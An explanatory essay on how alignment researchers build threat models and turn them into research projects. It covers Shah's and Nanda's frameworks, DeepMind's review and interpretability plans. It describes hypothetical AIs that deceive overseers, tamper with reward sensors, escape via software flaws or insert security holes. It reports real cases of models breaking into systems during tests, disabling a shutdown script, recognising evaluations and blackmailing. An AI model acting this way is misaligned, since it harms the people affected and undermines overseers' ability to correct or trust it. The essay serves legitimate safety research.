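# Starting alignment research from an explicit threat model

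## What does it mean to start from a threat model?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some of it deals with models already in use, but much of it concerns systems more capable than today's, because the outcomes that worry alignment researchers most, including human extinction, would probably require such systems. Researchers may start too late if they wait for these systems to exist, so many have to guess what the systems will be like. Almost any topic in machine learning can look relevant under some guess.

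One way to choose an alignment research topic is to write down how AI could come to cause a catastrophe, and then pick work that would make that course of events less likely. Researchers call the written account a threat model.

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. NIST, the US standards agency, describes *threat modeling* in its glossary as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack on a system and its defence. In practice, an engineer has to specify what the attacker wants and can do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a detailed example in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread he ran in spring 2021, in which the attackers might know one or two unpublished software flaws, want to steal data or take a service offline, and have a helper inside the company who lacks administrator rights.

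A security engineer already has the system and needs to imagine only the intruder. Alignment researchers have a harder job because they also have to imagine the system, which in many of their scenarios is itself the intruder.

### Shah's two halves

Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, split that imagining into two jobs. He gave the talk on 14 February 2021 to an online meetup of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. He had recently joined the artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but was speaking for himself. In the talk, he used AGI to mean a powerful AI system and deliberately left the level of power vague. The abstract in the announcement, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, defines a threat model roughly as a story that leads from today's world to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Given a good story,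 you can judge a piece of research by how much less likely it makes that story.

A threat model combines a development model, which describes how very capable AI gets built, with a risk model, which describes how that AI leads to catastrophe.

Shah argued that without a development model, nobody can tell whether a proposed solution will apply to real systems, and that without a risk model, it is hard to find solutions at all. Shah also argued that both models must describe the same kind of AGI, so a development model that ends with a chatbot is incompatible with a risk model that starts with a perfectly rational planner. Shah admitted that the field did not yet have compelling examples.

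He supported the argument by asking, for each of several candidates, how likely AGI is to look like that and what could avert the risk.

The classic candidate for a threat model is the utility maximizer, an agent that assigns a number to every outcome and takes whatever action leads to the highest one. Its risk model is well worked out. An agent that plans hard toward almost any goal has reason to gain power and resources and to avoid being switched off, because these help it reach the goal. This risk model readily suggests solutions. Designers could build an agent that settles for good enough (mild optimization), penalise it for changing the world more than the task requires (impact regularization), or have it learn the right goal by watching how people behave. But this candidate has no development model, so when Shah's slide raised the question of whether AGI would be a utility maximizer,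 he answered with a typed shrug. If AGI turns out to be a neural network with no explicit utility function, its designers will have nothing to adjust to make it maximize less.

Deep reinforcement learning and language models have the opposite problem. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A language model learns by filling in missing text, such as the last word of a sentence. Both were active research programmes in 2021, and Shah thought that either could plausibly lead to AGI. When asked what would avert the risk from them, he shrugged again. Researchers can know how a system is trained without knowing what would go wrong with it, and until they know that, they have no specific problem to fix.

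Shah's own candidate, which he called bad generalization, has both halves. Its development model is that neural networks trained on diverse tasks develop general skills, as in language models and deep reinforcement learning. Shah called this model debatable and rated it more likely than not. It has held up well, since the most capable systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on very diverse data. The other half is that the world then changes, for instance through a pandemic. The AI uses its general reasoning to adapt and still has a large effect on the world, but it no longer does what people want.

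He drew five lines of work from the story, and a hypothetical case helps show how they differ. Suppose a company trains an AI to run its supply chain, and full warehouses coincide with satisfied customers throughout training. The AI comes to pursue full warehouses. When a pandemic breaks the link, the AI skillfully fills the warehouses with goods that hospitals are short of.

- Training on the right objective would mean rewarding the AI for customers who get what they need, and ignoring stock levels.
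- With interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, researchers could check which of the two concepts the network had learned.
- In adversarial training, they would go looking for situations in which full warehouses and satisfied customers come apart, and train the AI on those.
- A different choice of training data or network architecture might lead the AI to generalize in the intended way from the start.
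- Failing all that, a monitor could notice that conditions no longer resemble the training data and hand control to a simple, cautious policy.

Someone who knows only that AGI will be a neural network would be unlikely to think of any of the five, and this is the best argument in the talk for having both halves. But the example is incomplete. By Shah's definition, a risk model should run all the way to existential catastrophe, and his stops at a powerful system doing something unwanted. It doesn't explain how the damage becomes irreversible, which fits his admission that compelling examples were lacking.

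To justify a project, a threat model also needs a theory of impact, which is the chain of steps by which the research would reduce the risk. Many researchers call this a "theory of change." The *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a survey of the field, gives one for research agendas such as capability evaluations. The reasoning for evaluations is that models usually have unnoticed abilities when they are first released, so developers can learn what security they already need by closely tracking which abilities appear and when.

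A researcher can explain how their work will reach the people who build AI while leaving the threat model in the background. When a reader asked Christiano for the theory of change behind his new Alignment Research Center, he gave a fairly definite answer that didn't describe any particular catastrophe. The centre would look for an algorithm that works well in practice and that AI companies could adopt immediately. It would then press for adoption by publishing, talking to people at the companies and advising those who wanted the companies to take alignment seriously.

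### Nanda's version

In *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, Neel Nanda (2021) sorted alignment research by the reasons people gave for doing it. He treated threat models as one of several ways to motivate research.

In Nanda's version of the threat-model approach, a researcher extrapolates from current AI and from theory to a specific story of how AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. The researcher then identifies problems in current or future systems that make the story more likely, and tries to solve them now. Nanda described three kinds of story that he thought most current research addressed. In the first, an AI with its own goals behaves well until it has enough power to take over. In the second, society hands more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured stand-ins for what people value, and comes to depend on them too heavily to correct the error.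 In the third, many parties acquire AGI at about the same time and fail to cooperate. All three are mostly risk models in Shah's sense, because they assume capable AI systems but depend little on how those systems were built.

Nanda distinguished this approach from two others that are easily confused with it. One is to start from a plan for building safe AGI, which begins with the outcome people want. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. The hope is that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, even when both debaters are smarter than the judge. Researchers who follow such a plan test its assumptions and look for ways it could fail. They need some idea of what could go wrong, but they choose what to study based on the plan.

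Robustly good approaches look useful under many scenarios without depending on any one of them. Nanda thought the case for such work was less rigorous than a chain of argument from a threat model, but harder to refute because it doesn't fail if a single premise is false. He warned that work considered "robustly good" could still do net harm.

Nanda's main example of a robustly good approach was interpretability, but a specific threat model had helped lead him to it. This was inner misalignment, in which a network ends up pursuing a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. He explained it by analogy with evolution. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and in the ancestral environment creatures that pursued food, status and pleasure reproduced well. Modern humans still pursue those things, but they use birth control. Training likewise selects a network for its results on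 the training data, and more than one goal can lead to good results there. If so, researchers can't tell from those results which goal the network has, and they have to look inside it. Nanda found this extremely compelling and called it a major factor in his decision to work on interpretability.

The categories overlap. Nanda himself said that most robustly good work also addresses some specific threat model, and that much of the work aimed at one threat model would still be useful if that model were wrong. In his case, the story gave him a reason to prefer one broad field to another, but it did not tell him which experiment to run.

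### How specific should the scenario be?

Nanda had asked Christiano in the 2021 thread, some months before publishing the overview, why people had written so little about concrete threat models. Christiano guessed at several reasons. Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so people retreat to vaguer stories that are more likely to be true. It is also unclear what to do with a concrete story once it is written. Writing one takes a long time, and somebody with the right background will spot an obvious error in it, which is demoralizing, particularly if others then hold the error against the author's whole view.

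Christiano was guessing at why other people did not write such stories. He had published several himself and called them something of a public good. His second guess is more damaging to Shah's advice, though, because even a wrong forecast can be useful to someone who knows what to do with it.

Nanda was surprised, because he had assumed that researchers' theories of change usually grew out of an underlying threat model. He reasoned that someone who fears a world run by AI systems that no human can understand would surely choose different work from someone who fears a single maximizer with a subtly wrong objective. Christiano replied that he thought most researchers have expectations about how explicitly AI systems will represent their preferences, how those preferences will relate to the training objective, and how well humans will understand the systems. A researcher can state a view on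 any one of these questions without writing a story. Christiano's doubts were mostly about fleshed-out stories, which commit their author to answers on all of the questions at once, along with many incidental facts.

Adding details to a threat model makes it less likely that all of them are right. Suppose a story has five independent details, each 80% likely to be right. The chance that all five are right is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With ten details, it is about 11%. Readers tend to feel the opposite, because more detail makes a story more vivid and therefore more convincing. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Real details are seldom independent, and the drop is smaller when they support one another.

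For someone choosing a project, however, the number that matters is the chance that the details the project depends on come true, not the chance that the whole story does. A project that depends on two of the five details is still relevant with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, whatever happens to the other three.

Nanda's later writing on threat models takes up both of Christiano's worries. He accepted that any specific story would be flawed. His defence was that research on a vague problem easily becomes meandering, more so when the technology in question does not exist yet, and that a flawed story still gives it a direction. As for detail, he tried to boil each story down to a small set of assumptions. His version of inner misalignment goes like this:

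1. Training settles on a network because it performs well on the training data.
2. Many different networks would perform about equally well.
3. Some of these work in importantly different ways inside.
4. Some of them have goals that their designers did not intend.
5. Training is likely, in practice, to produce one of those.

Nanda thought the second assumption trivially true, the third much less obvious but plausible, the fourth plausible in theory, and the fifth a total unknown. Setting out the story as a list of assumptions suggests investigating the fifth, for instance by training networks whose skills carry over to new situations while their goals do not. This partly answers Christiano's complaint that the use of a story is unclear. DeepMind's safety team had a similar use in mind in its 2022 *Threat Model Literature Review*, which weighs the strengths and weaknesses of published threat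 models by how far each helps researchers to generate and prioritise projects.

Richard Ngo, by contrast, thought most threat modelling had too little detail, writing in *AGI safety career advice* (2023) that it "is not concrete enough to be useful". He still made threat modelling the main exception to his advice that junior researchers should assume conceptual work is useless until it ends in working code or a proved theorem. Among other things, he wanted to see research into the specific ways people are likely to deploy AGI and the vulnerabilities it could exploit there.

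Ngo and Christiano disagree less than this makes it sound. Christiano was talking about the odds that a full story comes true, and Ngo about whether a story contains enough to act on. The claim that AI systems will seize power because their goals differ from ours is short and hard to refute, but no experiment follows from it. Suppose someone adds that the AI will be writing code inside the company that trained it, with access to the software that monitors it. The claim is now less likely to be true, but a researcher can test whether a present-day model would tamper with its monitor and whether anyone would notice. That makes the detail worth adding. The name of the company and the year are not worth adding, because they would make the claim even less likely without affecting any research project.

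A shorter horizon also means fewer guesses. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reposted as *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah said that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, depending on the project, and does not try to forecast every problem that AI development will bring, however distant.

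## What did DeepMind's safety team do with the idea?

On 1 November 2022, Shah and seven colleagues on DeepMind's AGI safety team (Zac Kenton, David Lindner, Vikrant Varma, Victoria Krakovna, Mary Phuong, Ramana Kumar and Elliot Catt) published *Threat Model Literature Review*, which covers ten threat models from alignment researchers. Nine were already public, and the tenth was Shah's own, which had not been written up publicly before. In a companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk), they sorted the ten and looked for one that the whole group found plausible. Krakovna later collected both posts in a series, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*.

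### Judging a scenario by its usefulness

The team judged arguments by how useful they were for choosing projects, so a careful argument could still do badly. It warned readers not to take its lists of strengths and weaknesses as overall verdicts.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is the clearest case. Carlsmith split the argument for catastrophe into six claims, starting with the claim that it will become feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they would gain from power over humans. He estimated the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the estimates to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. The DeepMind team liked the breakdown because it helps people find where they disagree. But the report has no development model explaining how such systems would come to be built,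 and the team thought this made it hard to derive concrete research questions. A researcher could accept all six claims and still not know whether to work on the training data, the reward or the inside of the network.

The team also suspected that multiplying the probabilities tends to make the answer too low, because people are rarely well enough calibrated to give a claim a probability near 100%. A forecaster who never goes above 90% cannot get more than 0.9^6, or about 53%, from six claims, however strong the evidence.

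*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, by Cohen and colleagues, is more useful. Suppose designers reward an AI for keeping a room at a set temperature, which the AI observes through a sensor. The AI could explain its rewards by the room's temperature or by the number the sensor shows. A sufficiently advanced AI could run an experiment, learn that the number determines its rewards, and tamper with the sensor. The argument depends on seven stated assumptions, and the DeepMind team praised it because researchers can attack those assumptions one by one. One assumption is that the AI has no strong built-in leaning toward the explanation its designers intended, so a researcher could try to find a training method that creates one.

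The team thought a threat model could be too detailed. They liked that Ngo's described a specific deep learning system that experimenters could work on, but warned that the specifics might go out of date. Ajeya Cotra had imagined one company training one model, "Alex", with human feedback on many kinds of tasks. The team suggested that specifying this training recipe might be unnecessary, since any method that produced a competent, creative planner would pose a similar threat.

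In his account of how a network could come to fake good behaviour, Evan Hubinger proposed using interpretability tools early, to see which goals are forming before deception starts. If developers instead penalise deception whenever the tools reveal it, training may teach the network to deceive in ways the tools miss. The team called his proposal a reasonable strategy, although they found the underlying argument not very rigorous.

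### Two causes and two paths

To sort the models, the team asked what technical fault starts the trouble and how the trouble becomes a catastrophe.

The team considered two faults. The first, *specification gaming*, requires bad feedback on the actual training data. They count feedback as good if it rewards exactly the outputs a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. An AI that learns to write persuasive falsehoods because human raters approved of them is gaming its specification. The team acknowledged that, awkwardly, one bad rating among millions is enough to put a failure in this category, even if that rating made no difference.

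*Goal misgeneralization* occurs on inputs unlike the training data. The AI's abilities carry over but its goal does not, so it competently pursues something its designers did not intend. The supply-chain AI described earlier is an example, because its feedback never rewarded a wrong action during training.

One path to catastrophe is *misaligned power-seeking*, in which an AI seeks power because power gives it more options for achieving a goal its designers did not intend. The other is the *interaction of multiple systems*. The team expected any realistic scenario to include many AI systems, so they used this label only when the danger comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

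Andrew Critch's "Production Web" describes the second path. Companies automate their managers, then their engineers, and trade mostly with one another. Goods become very cheap, but even board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The outcome is the same whichever job is automated first, because competition pushes every company in the same direction.

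Christiano wrote two of the three remaining models. One is the story about easily measured goals that Nanda also used. In the other, AI systems come to want influence, behave well while that is the best way to get it, and stop behaving well when it no longer is. In the third model, Nate Soares argued that an AI's capabilities will at some point generalize much further than the techniques meant to align it. *Threat Model Literature Review* classifies the ten models as follows. The question marks are in the original and mark combinations that none of them covered.

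| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | Cohen and colleagues | Carlsmith, Christiano (influence), Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares, Hubinger |
| Interaction of multiple systems | Critch, Christiano (easily measured goals) | ? | ? |

Five of the ten models share a cell. The team took this as evidence that alignment researchers agree more about the source of the risk than their arguments suggest. The evidence is fairly weak, because the team had picked popular writings in which the main source of risk was technical, and one of the five models was Shah's. The empty cells are more useful for planning research. The team admitted that it had not analysed the multiple-systems path much, and invited others to fill the gap.

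### Shah's program search

Shah's contribution, which the team called "program search", is an attempt to make the development model as undemanding as possible. He replaced the complicated methods that developers really use with a deliberately crude one:

1. Start with a neural network whose parameters, θ, are random.
2. Draw a small random change, δ.
3. If the network with parameters θ + δ does better on the training task than the network with parameters θ, keep the change.
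4. Repeat from step 2 a very large number of times.

Shah claimed that whatever method leads to AGI will have much the same safety properties as this one. That requires a long search with frequent, informative feedback, a network flexible enough to represent many different programs, and a task that is hard to do well without powerful capabilities. Both a scaled-up language model and an AI trained on tens of thousands of tasks at once would fit this description.

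The risk model is that the search finds a program that roughly imitates *consequentialist* reasoning, because such reasoning helps with almost any hard task. A perfect consequentialist would list every possible plan, predict the consequences of each, score them on some metric M, and carry out the highest-scoring one. M need not be the measure that the search used to compare networks. The danger arises if M differs greatly from how humans would judge outcomes and far more resources would allow a far higher score.

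Shah illustrated this with an AI whose metric is the number of paperclips, and three plans it might consider.

- It outputs the meaningless string "xpiqn" forever. This adds roughly zero paperclips.
- It orders a million paperclips with money from its designer's bank account. The designers notice and switch it off, so the score is about a million.
- It does whatever humans want while secretly looking for unknown software flaws. When it finds a good enough one, it breaks into other data centres, copies itself, makes sure nobody can turn it off, and only then works out the best way to make paperclips. The score is astronomically large.

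The AI picks the hacking plan, or one that scores even higher. Humans lose control because they would otherwise use their power to make something other than paperclips. The AI doesn't need to hate humans or want power for its own sake. This story goes further than Shah's 2021 example, which stopped at a powerful system doing something unwanted.

The hacking plan looks just like good behaviour in its early stages, so testing what the AI does would not reveal it. The example depends heavily on the word "roughly", because no real computer could list every plan. Shah said a key uncertainty was what a practical approximation would look like and whether it would have the same implications. The hacking plan is also much more complicated than the other two, so a limited planner might never find it. The team replied that some dangerous plans have short descriptions, but still wanted a better argument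 that training would produce this kind of reasoning.

### The team's own threat model

The team then asked which threat model would be the most likely explanation if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe. They gave their answer in *Clarifying AI X-risk*, though members did not agree on every detail.

**Development model**

- Developers scale up foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, and fine-tune them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes outputs that people rate highly more likely.
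- AGI needs few further fundamental innovations.

**Risk model**

- The main source of risk is a mix of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, with slightly more of it coming from goal misgeneralization.
- A misaligned consequentialist arises and seeks power. Perhaps this happens mainly during RLHF, because the tasks used there benefit more from planning than the original training does.
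- Nobody catches it, because the AI behaves well to avoid correction (*deceptive alignment*). Perhaps a scratchpad for memory and planning speeds this up.
- Important people do not understand what is happening, and society responds inadequately to early warnings that AI systems can plan, understand their own situation and deceive. Perhaps it is unclear who controls AI development.
- Interpretability is hard.

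The question takes a catastrophe as given, so the answer doesn't show how likely one is. The answer is enough for choosing between two projects that both address misalignment, but it doesn't help someone decide between working on misalignment and working on, say, the use of AI by terrorists.

### Is deliberate deception a needless detail?

In the comments on the post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the story had too many parts. He argued that RLHF already rewards AI systems for deceiving people whenever a misleading answer gets a better rating than an honest one, so the story didn't need an AI that reasons about consequences, seeks power, and lies to get it. Wentworth thought Christiano's story about easily measured goals was more likely because it requires fewer assumptions to end in disaster.

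Shah replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is that doom happens, and that nobody can do anything with that story. In his view, each added detail should keep most of the probability and suggest a way to attack the problem.

Shah thought deliberate deception did both. While humans can still switch an AI off, an AI that never thinks about deceiving them will choose plans that involve asking them to help with its bad goals, and they will stop it. He expected AI systems to become capable of deliberate deception well before any of them was powerful enough to ignore humans. He put the odds that a misalignment catastrophe would involve explicit deception at about 20 to 1, or about 95%. Deliberate deception also gives researchers a way to attack the problem, because an AI that deceives people on purpose must in some sense know that it is doing something they do not want. Researchers can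 try to get that knowledge out of it, which is a much smaller job than teaching it everything humans value.

Wentworth had two main doubts. He thought wiping out humanity would not take that much capability, and he expected deception to work more like human self-deception. People often mislead others by first telling themselves a flattering story, without ever deciding to lie. If training rewards habits like that, a researcher who searches an AI's thoughts for plans to deceive may find none. Shah found this plausible but still thought researchers could reasonably hope to notice the problem by extracting what the AI knew. Wentworth agreed this was possible in principle, provided they looked for something more general than thoughts about deception.

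Shah's test is a good way to choose research, but he had no data to support his odds of 20 to 1. A reader who thinks the odds are closer to even has much less reason to focus on deliberate deception.

Another commenter complained that the analysis left out bad human decisions, and pointed out that deploying an AGI that plans single-mindedly toward a simple metric would be a terrible decision. The team had said it was leaving out scenarios in which the main problem was how people chose to use AI. But its own threat model still depends on human failure at the end, when society does too little about the warnings.

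### What changed in 2023 and 2025

In March 2023, Krakovna and Shah shared slides from a talk that connected the threat model to the team's projects. The team had added to its development model that AGI would plausibly pursue goals coherently in new situations and understand that it was an AI in training. It now expected the misaligned consequentialist to arise mainly during RLHF, dropping an earlier "perhaps". The larger change was the addition of a plan. Some projects, such as better human oversight, were meant to build an aligned system directly. Others, such as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, would let developers see when training was going wrong. The team hoped that the most harmful outcomes would come from an AI that "knows" it is doing something unwanted, as Shah had argued in the comments.

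In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) turned the short development model into a set of assumptions, each supported by arguments, and drew a practical consequence from each. For example, they thought powerful AI was plausible by 2030, so they preferred safety measures that developers could quickly add to existing training methods. They expected capabilities to grow fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort, so they planned for the next few generations of AI and left arbitrarily powerful systems for later.

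The paper, which has thirty authors including Nanda, covers deliberate misuse by humans as well as misalignment. It sets aside harms from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, on the grounds that they often need new norms or institutions. The plan therefore leaves out most of the bottom row of the 2022 table, which was already the emptier one.

The authors came to worry most about deceptive alignment. In one of their scenarios, developers reward a coding AI based on how many of its changes they put into use. The AI learns the goal of getting its changes accepted, whether or not the code is good. Once the developers trust it and relax their checks, it slips in a security hole that lets it release code without review.

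The team also widened the definition of an AI knowing that it is causing harm. The definition covers any reason for an output that is present in the AI or its training, including ingrained habits that the AI cannot put into words. It can therefore include the self-deception Wentworth had described, although such habits may be harder to find than an explicit plan.

Shah and colleagues thought it very likely that more capable AI systems would learn to plan, and they called specification gaming very common. They were much less sure that goal misgeneralization would produce harmful long-term goals, rating the chance as anywhere from "very unlikely to plausible" because nobody had yet observed it doing so. In 2022 the team had named goal misgeneralization as the slightly larger source of risk. That doesn't contradict the later rating, since the 2022 judgment assumed a catastrophe, but together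 they make the link between goal misgeneralization and harmful goals an obvious target for research.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises the same point as a criticism, arguing that no known case of goal misgeneralization comes close to what a catastrophe would require and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. It adds that current language models can easily explain why a badly specified goal should not override everything else. This last argument is weak against deceptive alignment, because a deceptive AI would understand what its designers wanted.

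In a later comment on the 2022 post, Krakovna said she still endorsed the classification and the consensus model and used them in her talks. She remained uncertain whether AI systems based on language models would become goal-directed enough for deceptive alignment.

Shah was more openly sceptical when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours on 4 December 2025. He considered catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but knew of no compelling argument that it would happen by default. Because developers were then running reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week at most, he thought the natural prediction was that AI systems would learn to grab short-term reward. That argument will weaken if developers train on longer tasks. He also thought that most examples of AI systems lying and scheming did not look much like a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal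 of its own.

### A comparison with real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The comparison with DeepMind's threat model is this report's, not Anthropic's.

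Parts of the threat model fit this incident. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It sought access as a means to an end, and each test run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. But its goal was to complete the exercise it had been given. Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning, but no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal evidence. Its assessment does not cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

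The biased reasoning looks more like Wentworth's picture than Shah's. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems over the record of the incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions if the record included the model's written reasoning, and about half if it did not.

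## How does a written scenario become a research project?

DeepMind's 2022 threat model describes an AI that behaves well in order to avoid correction. A researcher who finds this plausible still has no experiment to run, because that AI doesn't exist yet.

In December 2025, Nanda's interpretability team at the company published a procedure for getting from the story to an experiment. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends it for *focused projects*, in which the researcher knows from the start what the work is for. Projects that begin with curiosity follow different rules. A focused project has three steps:

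1. State the project's theory of impact.
2. Choose a North Star, a stepping-stone goal on that path which would leave people better prepared for AGI if they reached it.
3. Find a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that shows whether the work is moving toward the North Star.

The theory of impact usually stays the same, since it is the reason for doing the project. The researcher can refine the North Star along the way, and should change the proxy task if it stops tracking the North Star.

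The team supervised one such project at MATS, a mentorship programme for people entering AI safety research. The theory of impact was that developers would benefit from more direct control over what a model learns during fine-tuning. Training data sometimes contain misleading cues that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training. The North Star was to control what the model learns despite such cues. For the proxy task, the two researchers trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several methods failed, they succeeded by deleting the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concept.

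### What makes a good proxy task?

The team tests a proxy task by imagining they have solved it and asking whether they would then believe they had made progress toward the North Star. If not, they need a different task.

Even a proxy task that passes can become a less reliable measure once researchers start optimising for it, an effect known as Goodhart's Law. The team's example is a lie detector that only catches a model when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that planned its lies more carefully. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxy task, by asking how a method could do well on it without achieving the real goal and by testing their methods on different data.

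Sometimes the best available proxy task is very poor. The team then usually advises waiting until models are capable enough to provide a better one, so a researcher can have a correct threat model and still have no project to work on this year.

### A worked example

Putting the 2022 threat model in front of one of the team's own examples gives a complete chain from scenario to experiment.

| Step | In this project |
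|---|---|
| Threat model | A capable AI pursues a goal its designers did not intend, and hides this so that they won't correct it. |
| Theory of impact | The AI knows that it is deceiving people. If researchers can extract that knowledge, developers can find out in time to retrain the model or hold it back. |
| North Star | Given a model that may be scheming, surface evidence of it. |
| Proxy task | Find a goal that other researchers have hidden in a present-day model. |

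The second row depends on Shah's argument that deliberate deception requires knowledge of the deception, and on the assumption that developers would act on what they found. In a companion post, Google DeepMind points out that a company would need strong evidence before taking drastic action, and that this is hard to get if a model misbehaves rarely and hides the evidence. That is why the North Star is to get evidence and not just a suspicion.

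The proxy task comes from Marks and colleagues, who ran an "auditing game". One group fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who did not know the goal, practised extracting it. Because the first group knew the goal, the auditors could not convince themselves that they had understood the model when they hadn't.

Finding the goal should change your mind to some extent, because the auditor has learned something about the model that the model did not reveal, which is close to what the North Star requires. But the researchers implanted this goal deliberately, and a goal that emerged by accident over a long training run might take a different form inside the network. A capable schemer might also know how audits work and prepare for them. The DeepMind team considers models with artificially implanted behaviour a poor place for open-ended exploration, because it is easy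 to end up studying quirks that won't generalise. It asks for a more convincing North Star and proxy task before it will back a project on such a model.

Researchers could make it harder for auditors to win the game for the wrong reasons. They could include some models with no hidden goal, to catch auditors who report one every time, and implant goals using several different training methods. Whether they need other kinds of models depends on their threat model. Someone who shares Wentworth's suspicion that AI deception will resemble human self-deception should include a model with a harmful habit that never appears as an explicit plan, though this is less necessary for someone who shares Shah's view.

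The same theory of impact can lead to other projects. The team suggests a second North Star, detecting deception in future AI systems. The proxy task is to catch today's models when they lie in natural settings, for instance about having faked a test. The team has doubts about this suggestion because researchers would first have to establish that the examples really are deception.

An earlier investigation shows how easily researchers could mistake confusion for scheming. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This resembles the self-preservation in many threat models, but the team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the maths or accepting the shutdown took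 priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. A detector built with those transcripts as examples of scheming would have detected confusion instead.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model. According to Google DeepMind, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested, and was choosing the most ethical action to pass.

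Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by *steering*, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers can record that activity for two prompts that differ mainly in whether they suggest a test. The difference between the recordings, called a steering vector, roughly captures the thought "this is a test", and subtracting it makes the model less likely to treat its situation as a test. After this subtraction, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The true rate may be different, because steering only partly removed the problem.

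The DeepMind team uses the case to illustrate its procedure. The theory of impact is that developers need to be able to evaluate how well aligned future models are. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model by steering it. The hard part is checking that the steering removed the model's awareness of the test and did not just make it behave worse.

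The researchers needed to optimise for suppressing test awareness and accept whatever misalignment rate resulted. If they had instead searched for the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, the resulting figure would not have shown how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Suppressing test awareness was still not a sufficient guide, because several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone, as other vectors did. The researchers had to keep experimenting to understand these results.

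The project began with someone at Anthropic wondering what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use, rather than with a theory of impact. The steered model blackmailed more. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research. The case is therefore good evidence that a proxy task can confirm an important result, but much weaker evidence that starting from a proxy task is the way to find one.

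### What went wrong with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will mean something to a person. DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders.

The team judged its progress mostly by how closely the autoencoder could reconstruct the original activity and how few features it needed to do so. Some new designs improved the trade-off between the two. But perfect reconstruction seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. The team thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether the method would do what it had hoped.

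The team learned much more from trying to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly wrong. Attempts to make models forget specific knowledge also went poorly. But autoencoders were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. The team concluded that autoencoders were useful for discovery but did not justify the effort the field was putting into them, and gave them lower priority. In the later Sonnet 4.5 work, autoencoders did not beat the simple steering vector.

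The team did have a theory of impact in 2024. It hoped that autoencoders would make any part of a model's internal activity readable, which would have made much of interpretability far easier. But it had no task that could clearly show whether this hope was wrong. Writing down a threat model and a theory of impact would probably not have saved those months unless the team had also chosen such a task.

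### Does writing it down lead to better choices?

The DeepMind team believes that having a guiding goal makes research more productive. When it searched transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro for strange behaviour, it found the work much less productive until it had such a goal in mind. But the team was judging its own projects, and no second team worked on the same problems in a different way for comparison.

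In winter 2023–24, MATS required all 63 of its scholars to submit a research plan with a threat model or risk factor, a theory of impact, and a project to carry it out. Former scholars graded the plans, and *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports a median score of 76 out of 100. The threat model counted for only 20 of the 100 points, and the median score on it was 15.

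Scholars also rated themselves at the start and end of the programme. Their average rating for building theories of impact rose by 1.25 on a ten-point scale, the smallest gain of the four abilities they rated. Their average rating for understanding the agendas of the major alignment organisations rose by 1.93.

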